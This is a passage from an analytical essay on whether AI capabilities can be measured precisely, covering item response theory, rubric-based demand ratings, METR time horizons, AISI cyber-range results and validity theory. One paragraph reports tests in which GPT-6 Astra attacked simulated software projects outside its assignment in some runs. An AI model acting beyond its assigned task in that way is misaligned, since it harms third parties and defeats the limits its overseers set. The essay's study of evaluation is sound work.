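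A realist could answer that item response theory solves this problem. With enough systems tested, the pattern of responses would show which questions are harder, just as the ECI works out which benchmarks are harder. Voudouris and colleagues object that difficulty then means only that many of the tested systems failed. Two questions can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, and researchers can't use the fitted numbers to work out how to write a new question of a given difficulty. The estimates also shift when researchers add strong systems to the data or remove weak ones, but a system's capability, they argue, can't depend on which other systems took the test.

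The objection is right that the estimates shift as models are added, but this doesn't show that the quantity being estimated is unreal. A surveyor's estimate of a mountain's height may change with more reference points even though the height hasn't changed. If the item response equation were true, adding models would make the estimates more precise without systematically raising or lowering them. The shifts are a problem when the equation is false, for example when tasks that were hard for older models are easy for new ones. Voudouris and colleagues accept item response models in which a theory of the task predicts its difficulty in advance, as some memory researchers' theories do. METR's time horizon also avoids the circularity, because the length of most tasks is set by timing human professionals before any AI system's results come in.

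Voudouris and colleagues therefore recommend that an evaluator first specify exactly which system is under test, then hypothesize which features of the situation cause it to succeed or fail. The evaluator should next measure those features without looking at the system's results, and only then vary them and map the effect. Forming the hypothesis is the step that most limits progress. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which features make a mathematics problem hard for a language model, but they point out that early scientists got better at measuring temperature even with wrong theories of heat.

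If the hypotheses were good enough, evaluators could measure dangerous capabilities on harmless tasks that share the relevant features, and extrapolate. Engineers estimate a material's strength this way, without loading it until it fails. The hard part, again, is finding features that the harmless and dangerous tasks really share.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The same formula applies to *propensities*, which are what a system tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which vary with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits, from propensities, which vary with incentives, such as how well the user justifies a request or whether there are signs of monitoring.

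A model's propensity to do something can change a lot while the demands of the task stay the same. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. The large drop is hard to explain as a change in what the model was able to do, although an instruction isn't quite the same as an incentive.

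Unlike a capability, a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, as when an assistant is too blunt or too evasive. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore replace the usual S-shaped curve with one that rises and then falls, so that a system does best when its propensity lies within an ideal range for the task. They found that adding propensities to capabilities improved their predictions of success. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a generic set of propensities, so that researchers can compare profiles instead of inventing new propensities for every problem. If propensities affect ordinary success, some of the benchmark performance that people attribute to ability is due to propensity.

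### Rating the demands in advance

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had already carried out a good part of this programme in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand that a question makes, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, because both can make a question harder without requiring more skill. In a well-known puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

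Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on consensus ratings, which correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 on average. The researchers say that the levels have no ground truth, and that a rubric must also predict results to justify its use.

They then tested 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one demand, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was rated higher than that one, plotted the model's success rate at each level of the demand, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct's ability for knowledge of natural science was 4.3, based on nearly 3,800 questions.

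Llama's average on those questions was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the test's 699 level-5 questions would lower the average to below 40%, but it wouldn't change the success rate at each level or the 4.3. Testing other models wouldn't change the 4.3 either, which answers the complaint about item response theory.

However, the example is a little too easy, because copies of a question are exactly as hard as the original, so the success rate at level 5 can't change. If the new level-5 questions were different, the 4.3 would stay the same only if the rubrics captured nearly everything that makes a question hard for Llama. Level-5 questions with difficulty that the rubrics missed would lower the curve, and the model would appear to have lost ability.

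The better test is therefore how well the ratings predict success on new questions. In the simplest case, an evaluator compares the model's abilities with the question's demands. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a small program for each model to estimate, from a question's ratings, the probability that the model will answer correctly. On familiar types of question, the program distinguishes successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, and its probabilities are considerably more accurate. On new tasks and new benchmarks, it predicts substantially better than the best alternative. A revised version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

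This is good evidence that the ratings track real causes of difficulty, since arbitrary labels would be unlikely to work on unseen benchmarks. It isn't evidence that these 18 demands are the right ones. Other researchers could write 12 or 30 rubrics, with different levels, and get different profiles that predict about as well. The value therefore still depends on the rubrics, although it no longer depends on which models took the test.

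### Whose disposition it is

Voudouris and colleagues argue that an evaluator has to name the system under test. Their example is a fragile glass in a padded box, where the glass is still fragile but the glass and box together are not. Similarly, a deployed chatbot with good filters may never produce harmful text that the model inside it could easily write. Harding and Sharadin call this *masking*, in which the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability as deployed.

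Everyone can see where the glass ends and the box begins, but a language model has no such boundary. Its core function only produces scores, and it needs other software to do anything an evaluator could mark as right or wrong. Every result is therefore a result for the function combined with some set-up. Harding and Sharadin admit that separating the core function from the rest is largely a convention. They suggest treating whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test as part of the model, and treating a very complex scaffold as a change to the model itself, but neither rule includes a threshold for how complex the scaffold must be.

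But drawing a wider boundary can make it unclear whether a test has measured the model or the people using it. In an *uplift* test, people attempt a dangerous task with a model's help, and evaluators measure how much the help improves their performance. Voudouris and colleagues point out that the result may depend more on features of the team, such as its size, motivation and knowledge of how to get round safeguards, than on the model.

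AISI's test of two OpenAI models in December 2026 shows how many conditions a single result can depend on. The test used Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network so far, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost one further run to an infrastructure fault.

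AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result doesn't describe the product the public uses. The models had no internet access. A setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. It also reports that one of the usual Windows defences was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

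Some of these conditions concern the model's set-up, and others concern the target. A key can open a door only until someone changes the lock, even though the key stays the same. Likewise, if network security improved worldwide, GPT-6.2 Astra could stop being "able to compromise a well-defended company network" without any change to the model, because that capability depends partly on how secure the networks are.

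GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the same simulation, so the conditions alone don't explain the newer models' success. But "GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise a hardened network" is shorthand for a longer claim that includes those conditions. According to Help Net Security, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

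### A definite value at each setting

A defender of precise values can accept that capability depends on conditions. Capability is then a function of those conditions, and it can have a definite value at each setting. Water, for example, boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest, but its boiling point at each pressure is still precise. JCGM's rules already allow a measurand of this kind.

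The Zero Energy result fits this description. GPT-6.2 Astra has some probability of success under AISI's conditions, and after 12 successes in 12 runs, the only doubt about its value is statistical. If the true probability were 78%, a perfect record would still occur about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Anything much lower is hard to believe, and more runs would narrow the range. AISI also plans to vary one of the conditions. According to Mathur, the next version will start some runs outside the network and others inside it, which will give an estimate under another set of conditions.

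An earlier AISI study measured more fully how performance depends on the computing budget. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks. Each tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by a similar amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill to get the gain. Once the budget is fixed, both the scores and the progress between models are definite. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

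If capability has a value only under stated conditions, a model has no single capability score. Suppose model A completes 12 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and 14 with 100 million, while model B completes 9 and 17. A is more capable at the smaller budget and B at the larger one. Further testing can't settle which is more capable overall, because both models' results at each budget are already known. Averaging over budgets would give a single number, but someone would first have to decide how much weight each budget gets.

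AI also has far more conditions than boiling water. Pressure accounts for nearly all the variation in the boiling point of pure water, so a chemist who states the pressure has said enough. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, which argues that every evaluation needs an explicit theory of capability, write a model's result on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ.

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying performance on the question, and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are systematic shifts. The shift s(xᵢ) comes from the phrasing of the question, r(h) from settings such as the amount of randomness, and g(c) from the context, such as hidden instructions. The dots stand for other shifts not listed.

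Random errors cancel out over many questions, but the effects of phrasing may not. A benchmark usually has one phrasing for each question, and the same few people tend to write them all. If their style happens to suit a model, adding more questions in that style won't remove the advantage. Evaluators can average results over several phrasings, but treating that average as the model's capability assumes that the effects of phrasing cancel out over all the ways people would naturally ask. Nobody knows how often people would use each phrasing, so this condition has no agreed setting, and the capability's value is therefore imprecise.

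Even with the conditions fixed, evaluators have to choose what to calculate from the answers. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, using several phrasings of the questions, and analysed the same results under four theories of capability. Plain averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. The other two theories divide performance into separate skills. Only one of them includes world knowledge as a skill, and it attributes many of the errors to gaps in that knowledge, so its scores for social reasoning were markedly higher. Each figure may be definite under its own theory, but the answers don't determine which theory to use.

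### Whether a model has a maximum

People who worry about misuse often want to know the most a model could do under any elicitation. Using this maximum seems to avoid the problem of weighting the conditions, because only the condition that produces the highest performance counts.

The maximum is easy to define mathematically. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so for any stated set of conditions there is a smallest number that the success rate never exceeds. For a model without tools, the set of possible prompts is finite, because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. Finding the best prompt is much harder, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, and testers will try only a handful.

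The larger difficulty is that "any elicitation" doesn't specify a set of conditions. If it includes prompts that contain the answer, every model that can copy text scores 100%. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying rules out such prompts, because the output then depends on the hint instead of the question. But a model with a chess program among its tools will play as well as the program, and a model helped by a human expert can do whatever the expert can. At some point between giving the model a clearer prompt and giving it a human expert, the evaluator begins to supply the ability instead of eliciting it.

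Extra training raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model, but they accept that if very little training is enough to produce a skill, the original model probably had it already. They suggest that the amount of computing required could measure how hard the skill is to elicit. That measure is sensible, but it is continuous and doesn't define a point at which the original model's abilities end.

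Repeated attempts can also make almost anything possible. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of a hard theorem, so with unlimited attempts it could do everything. They avoid counting such a program as capable by requiring reliability. Real cases are less clear-cut. A model that succeeds 1% of the time is unreliable, but someone who can tell when it has succeeded and can make 500 independent attempts has a 99% chance of getting what they want.

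Nobody has yet found the computing budget at which performance stops improving, and AISI found no plateau up to 100 million tokens in its earlier study. Suppose a model completes 10 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and gains 5.9 more with each tenfold increase, in line with the largest improvement that AISI observed. If the trend continued, the model would finish all 32 steps at about 54 billion tokens, which would cost about $124,000 at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Its maximum would then be 32 only because the test has 32 steps. The number of steps it could complete for $200 or $20,000 would be better defined and more useful to know.

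An evaluator can get a definite maximum by listing the options, such as the best success rate that any of these 50 prompts achieves with these tools at no more than $1,000 per attempt. But the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all 50 prompts have a true success rate of 70% and the evaluator tries each on a fresh draw of 100 questions, the top score will typically be about 80%. The evaluator has to test the winning prompt again on new questions to find out that it is no better than the others.

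Such a maximum is also only a lower bound on what a more determined team could achieve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI stressed its results show the models' minimum capabilities, and that their true capabilities are probably greater. Help Net Security reports that AISI expects the models to perform better with better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide. Estimates of the maximum can keep rising with more effort as long as evaluators find better methods. If the estimates stop rising, the model may have reached its limit, or the evaluators may have failed to find a better method.

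## The view that scores rank models but cannot say how far apart they are

Someone can believe that newer AI models are more capable than older ones and still doubt that anyone can say by how much. On this view, capability scores are like the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness without measuring how much harder one is than another. Gregory Lewis defended the view in August 2026, starting from two well-known graphs of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly in a straight line, which suggests steady improvement. METR's time horizon, plotted in minutes on a linear axis, curves steeply upwards, which suggests an explosion. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same graph with differently stretched vertical axes, and that nobody knows which axis is right.

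Many claims about AI are about the size of the gaps between models. For example, "progress is speeding up" means that recent gaps are larger than earlier ones over the same length of time, and a ranking can't show that. If a company releases a much stronger model in one go, the top rank rises by one, but if it releases the same improvement as a hundred small upgrades, the top rank rises by a hundred.

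Order is easier to establish than distance, because a test only loosely related to an ability can still rank models on it. In Lewis's football example, sprinting speed has a true zero and a proper unit, and faster players are better, other things being equal. But it doesn't follow that a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better at football. Inferring the size of a gap in ability from a gap in test scores requires something close to a law connecting the two.

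### Order and quantity

Lewis's argument comes from Joel Michell's criticism of psychological testing. Michell (2008) explains in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that an attribute is a quantity only if its levels have a consistent order and, whenever one level exceeds another, some third level equals the difference. With length, for example, a short rod can make up the difference between two longer ones.

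Psychological theories can sometimes explain why one question is harder than another, but Michell points out that they can't explain what would make a question require exactly twice as much ability. He calls the field "pathological" because researchers assume that the attributes they measure are quantities, don't test that assumption, and don't acknowledge making it.

Item response models seem to provide the missing evidence, since they produce intervals and researchers test the models against data. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replies that the intervals come from assumptions about luck. If luck had no effect, a test-taker would pass every question below their level of ability and fail every question above it. Two people whose abilities fell between the same pair of neighbouring questions would get identical results, and the results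 would not show how far apart the questions were. The models calculate distances from how gradually success rates fall as questions get harder, and they assume a shape for that fall. Better testing conditions normally make a measurement more precise, but removing all luck from these tests would leave only an order.

The intervals may still be real despite this paradox. Errors caused by luck can be evidence of distance, since two weights that people often confuse are probably close together. But converting a rate of confusion into a distance requires knowing how luck affects answers at every point on the scale, and item response models assume a form for that effect.

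Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, admit that when an item response model fits badly, the misfit doesn't show which assumption is false, because the model assumes a single ability and a particular curve as well as that the ability is quantitative. They defend this as normal science, which always tests assumptions together. *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism* also rejects the claim that psychometrics is pathological, arguing that ordinary work in the field, such as choosing between rival models of the same data, shows no disregard for evidence.

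Michell replies that a good fit is weak evidence, because test designers discard the questions that fit badly. In one of Michell's studies, attitude statements with only an ordered structure produced answers that fitted an item response model almost perfectly.

A more direct test exists, and it doesn't require choosing a curve in advance. Suppose three AI models attempt three tasks many times, with these success rates:

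| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| Model C | 60% | 70% | 90% |

Every task ranks the models in the same order, with C best and A worst, and all three models do worst on task 1 and best on task 3. Yet no set of abilities and difficulties can produce these figures if success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Here A, B and C also stand for the models' abilities, and D₁, D₂ and D₃ stand for the tasks' difficulties. A does better on task 2 than B does on task 1, so A − D₂ > B − D₁. B does better on task 3 than C does on task 2, so B − D₃ > C − D₂. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling B and D₂ gives A − D₃ > C − D₁, so A should do better on task 3 than C does on task 1. But A gets 50% on task 3 and C gets 60% on task 1.

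Psychometricians call this check *double cancellation*. If a large set of tasks passed it and the longer checks of the same kind, that would be real evidence that scores measure how far apart models are. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out, a real ability may affect some questions differently from others. For example, strong test-takers may overthink a question that weaker ones get right. The check also assumes that every task has the same slope, which isn't true of the benchmarks in the ECI.

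### How the assumed curve sets the gaps

The *link function* is the assumed curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability of success. Epoch AI and METR both use the logistic curve, but others are available. *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data*, a study of the scoring of international school tests, describes two alternatives that are lopsided where the logistic curve is symmetrical. If x is ability minus difficulty, the three curves are:

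- logistic: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
- complementary log-log: p = 1 − e^(−e^x)
- log-log: p = e^(−e^(−x))

Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark. Solving each equation for x gives the distances between them:

| Link function | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1 to 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1 to 1.4 |
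| Log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 1 to 2.7 |

The models' answers and their order are the same in every row. Only the assumption about the curve differs, and it changes how much bigger the second improvement appears to be than the first.

Testing the models on more benchmarks may not reveal which curve is right. Suppose the logistic curve is correct, and the three models score 12%, 27% and 73% on a second, harder benchmark. If both benchmarks have the same slope, a researcher who used the complementary log-log curve and matched the middle score would predict 62% for the strongest model. That is 11 points too low, which is a good reason to reject the curve. But if the slope can differ between benchmarks, as it can in the ECI, the researcher can match the upper two scores exactly and predict 11% for the weakest model instead of 12%, an error too small for most benchmarks to detect.

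Lewis regards the choice of a single curve as a fairly minor problem for the ECI. Replacing each model's index with its rank gives a similar picture, and the two have a correlation of about 0.97. Lewis worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. The last few points on one benchmark may come from its hardest questions, so that going from 88% to 95% takes a large improvement, while on another the same rise is easy. If new benchmarks differ in shape from old ones, the trend in the index may bend even though the models are improving steadily.

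The choice of curve matters more for the most capable models METR tests, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. In an analysis for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry fitted about a dozen curves to the results. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model was best at predicting results withheld from the fitting, but several other curves did about equally well.

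Barry also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on trivial tasks had made the logistic curve shallower, which pushed up the point where it crosses 50%. Removing them made the curve steeper and brought that point down. If a better record can lower a model's score, the scores may not even rank two close models correctly.

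Researchers also disagree about why AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing per minute of a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves, which engineers use to describe how a machine's risk of failure changes as it ages, and this analysis persuaded Ord that the risk probably falls as the task goes on. If so, agents are better at very long tasks, and worse at short ones, than Ord's first curve implied.

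In such comparisons, the ranking of models tends to hold up better than the size of their scores. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested AI models on mathematical programming problems and compared a logistic curve with one in which the success rate falls exponentially as the time humans take increases. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order, but their estimates of the models' time horizons agreed only to the order of magnitude.

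### Lewis's dilemma

A researcher can get real intervals by accepting stricter conditions. In the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question. Chess ratings work nearly the same way, since a given rating gap implies the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale.

Chess ratings are useful because being good at chess more or less means winning at chess. Lewis objects that being good at mathematics isn't the same as being likely to answer a particular set of mathematics questions correctly. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly rises from 50% to 73% to 88%, it has taken two equal steps in log-odds, but its mathematical ability may not have improved by the same amount each time.

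The psychometrician Susan Embretson had already accepted much of this argument. Michell quotes her as writing that for latent attributes "there is no natural metric". She still defends the Rasch model because an interval has the same meaning across its scale for the chance of solving questions. Michell replies that a scale's usefulness isn't evidence that the attribute behind it is a quantity.

Methods that Robert Mokken introduced in 1971 assume less. They require only that success never becomes less likely as ability rises, and that the curves for different questions don't cross. These conditions are easier to believe because they don't specify the shape of any curve, but they yield only a ranking. Lewis's dilemma is that strong assumptions give intervals for success at answering test questions, while weak assumptions give only an order for the ability itself. The ECI's assumptions fall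 between the two, and Lewis thinks it has both problems. Its slopes vary, so one unit doesn't add the same log-odds on every benchmark, and it still measures success on benchmarks rather than the ability itself.

### Minutes as a unit

METR's time horizon does not fully avoid the dilemma. Minutes have a true zero and are a unit everyone understands, but equal numbers of minutes do not necessarily represent equal amounts of capability. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If equal numbers of minutes did represent equal amounts of capability, this one upgrade, which added 426 minutes, would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5.

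Lewis admits that this example may be unfair, since the estimates are very uncertain at that length and the upgrade was unusually large. On the 80% horizon, the upgrade was only about 40% as big as all earlier growth. But the argument doesn't depend on these two models. If a quantity keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth. This remains true if all the horizons are multiplied by a constant or have a constant added to them.

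Counting doublings instead of minutes gives a more believable comparison. Progress from GPT-2's 2 seconds to Opus 4.5's 293 minutes was about 13 doublings, and the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was about 1.3, a tenth as much.

Lewis offers a reason why doublings might be the better unit. Perhaps the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty:

time = k × 10^(difficulty − human ability),

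where k is a constant. Taking logarithms gives log(time) = difficulty − human ability + log k, so each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time by the same amount. An AI model that improved by equal steps would then have an exponentially growing horizon, and the exponential would be a fact about how people work rather than about AI.

There is some evidence for this. People's times on the same task tend to vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and METR's staff were about ten times faster than hired programmers on tasks from METR's own code. If Lewis is right, a task's length depends on who does it, so a two-hour task for one programmer is a one-hour task for a better one, and METR's horizons depend partly on whom it hired. But Lewis accepts that the figures can't show whether equal steps or equal multiples are the "real" growth in capability.

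METR claims less for its graph than many people who use it do. In a note on the measure's limits, Thomas Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate (METR, 2026). An AI system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Kwa still defends the long-run doubling rate, which depends much less on how METR measured individual tasks than any single horizon does.

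### How human time converts into difficulty for AI

Doublings of task length are good units only if each one makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time humans took, but that tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty. Moss also found that the data couldn't distinguish a steady rate of doubling from an accelerating one. The steady trend reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, while an accelerating trend that fits about equally well reaches it in November 2027.

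Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the conversion in more detail, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems completed it, and at the same time fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time the task takes humans. METR's method assumes that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian assumed only that longer tasks are not easier on average.

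Their curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes has hardly improved on tasks of any length.

To check the curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks and predicted the results on them. Their two models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

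The flat stretch is stronger evidence than the exact shape of the rest of the curve. Estimated difficulties depend on the logistic link, and a different link would space them differently. But if AI systems complete 30-minute tasks almost as often as 2-minute ones, that remains true whichever link is used.

Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results is more favourable to METR's graph. They estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes, and rescaled these estimates to compare them with the logarithms of METR's published horizons. The two sets of numbers matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than METR's horizons matched the pair's own corrected horizons. On a logarithmic axis, METR's graph is therefore a good graph of ability in the Rasch sense, though its labels in minutes are somewhat misleading. Its straight line represents roughly steady growth in the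 log-odds of completing METR's tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the conversion should stay linear for tasks longer than METR's current ones. If week-long tasks turned out to be only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, time horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability.

### Whether capability could acquire a unit

Lewis's view allows for some knowledge of the sizes of gaps, since people can often put gaps in order. The United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger than the first, even though democracy has no unit. In the example with three link functions, the step from 50% to 88% was always larger than the step from 27% to 50%. A ranking of gaps can also limit their sizes. If the gap from A to B is larger than the gap from B to C, which is larger than the gap from C to D, then the first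 gap must be more than a third of the distance from A to D. Enough comparisons of this kind would produce something close to an interval scale, but people would have to agree on them, and they disagree about how big the recent advances in AI have been.

Economic measures already have a unit, money, and Lewis thinks they are the least bad option. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows fairly directly what it is worth to them. But capability can rise without a matching rise in worth. Lewis notes that METR's time horizons rose from about one hour to about five while its studies of programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up. Price is also an unreliable guide to how hard a job is for AI. Kwa mentions that on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with a model's chance of completing it, and Kwa doesn't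 know why.

The most hopeful comparison is with temperature. Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* that people could at first rank temperatures but not say how far apart they were. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury, alcohol and other liquids expand unevenly, and each worked only over a limited range. Scientists had no independent scale to check them against, but they eventually developed one that didn't depend on any one liquid.

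AI researchers have some of the same advantages, and a few that psychologists lack. They can reset a model and test it again without fatigue affecting the results, or disable part of it to see what changes. Language models' error in predicting text also falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, and Lewis speculates that a theory of capability might start from such regularities.

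Lewis sees three ways in which measuring AI differs from measuring temperature. Before thermometers, people agreed fairly well about what was hotter than what, but they disagree sharply about AI. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave nearly the same scale, while AI measures differ as much as a straight line differs from an exponential curve. Early thermometer-makers could also check their instruments against freezing and boiling water, but AI has few such fixed points, and people keep designing new benchmarks around tasks that are difficult for current models.

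*Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) gives a more basic reason to doubt that every ordering can become a quantity. The levels of some attributes have an order, but the steps between them differ in kind. Binet, who constructed the first intelligence scale, said that his scale classified people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities and didn't measure their intelligence. AI capability might be similar. Moving from finishing a line of code to writing a whole program may require planning, and moving from there to running a software project may require judging what users need. If so, the two steps differ in kind, and we can't compare their sizes.

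*Causal Rasch models* disputes this view, comparing the measurement of reading ability to measuring temperature with a medical thermometer. Reading is easier to measure this way because researchers can rate a text's difficulty from the text itself. Most AI tasks don't yet have a comparable theory of difficulty.

### Whether anything lies behind the measures

Lewis also considers the deflationary view that there is no further fact about capability behind the measures. On this view, AI progress is roughly linear in ECI points and exponential in minutes, and it makes no sense to ask which it "really" is.

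This answer would undercut several of Lewis's own arguments. If the measures don't reflect any underlying quantity, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 has no true size that measuring in minutes could exaggerate. Lewis also couldn't object that the Rasch model has the right intervals for the wrong quantity, because there would be no right quantity to measure.

Lewis stops short of accepting the view that scores can only rank models. People use vague words correctly without being able to define them, and they can tell when a definition is bad. Nobody can say exactly what musicianship is, but defining it as the number of notes played per second would be wrong. Similarly, a measure that counts one version upgrade as a bigger gain than the whole history of computing is a poor measure of what people mean by capability.

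That is enough to reject some scales, but it doesn't pick out a single correct one. Two scales could both fit everything people mean by "capable" and still give different answers about whether AI improved more this year than last. Further testing of the models wouldn't settle which scale was right.

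## The view that a measurement is valid only for a particular use

Many researchers who study testing think it makes no sense to call a test valid without saying what conclusion it is meant to support. A written exam on road signs may be good evidence that a person knows the signs but poor evidence that they can park. The score is the same in both cases, so validity must be a property of the inference from the score to the conclusion rather than of the score itself.

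The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick later extended the idea to how people use scores and the consequences of that use. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this tradition to AI and notes that several professional bodies for educational and psychological testing endorse it.

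Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, recommended writing out the whole argument from score to decision and checking each step. Suppose a hospital wants to use a chatbot because it scored 90% on a medical licensing exam. The hospital is assuming that the answers were marked correctly, that the chatbot would do as well on other questions of the same kind, that success on exam questions carries over to real patients, and that a system this good with patients would improve the hospital's care. Adding exam questions supports only the second assumption, so the estimate could converge on exactly 90% and still not help the hospital decide whether to use the chatbot.

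### Whether a test has to measure something real

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) disagree with this tradition in *The Concept of Validity*. They argue that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the differences in its results. The psychologist McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, points out that we can fall short of this standard in two ways. We may be confident that a trait exists but not that it causes the differences in the test's results, or we may not know whether the trait exists at all.

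The two accounts differ when a number predicts an ability without measuring it. A language model's size, counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), predicts some of its test scores. In Kearns's data, size explains 52% of the variation in scores on a task about joke versions of famous names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying. Someone who knew nothing else about two models could reasonably choose the larger one for the joke task, and on the use-based view that inference may be valid. On Borsboom's account, parameter count doesn't measure a sense of humour, because being good at jokes doesn't cause a model to have more parameters. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute produces the scores, instead of what the scores correlate with.

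This is the dispute about precise values in another form. If a real attribute causes the scores, two tests of "reasoning" that disagree can't both measure it accurately. If validity applies only to the inferences drawn from scores, both tests can be good, one for choosing a physics tutor and the other for choosing a legal assistant.

Someone can hold the use-based view and still believe that the attribute exists. Salaudeen and colleagues say their approach suits both people who think "reasoning" is a convenient shared idea and people who think it is a real property of AI systems. Their approach lets evaluators use a score before settling that question, while Borsboom's definition does not.

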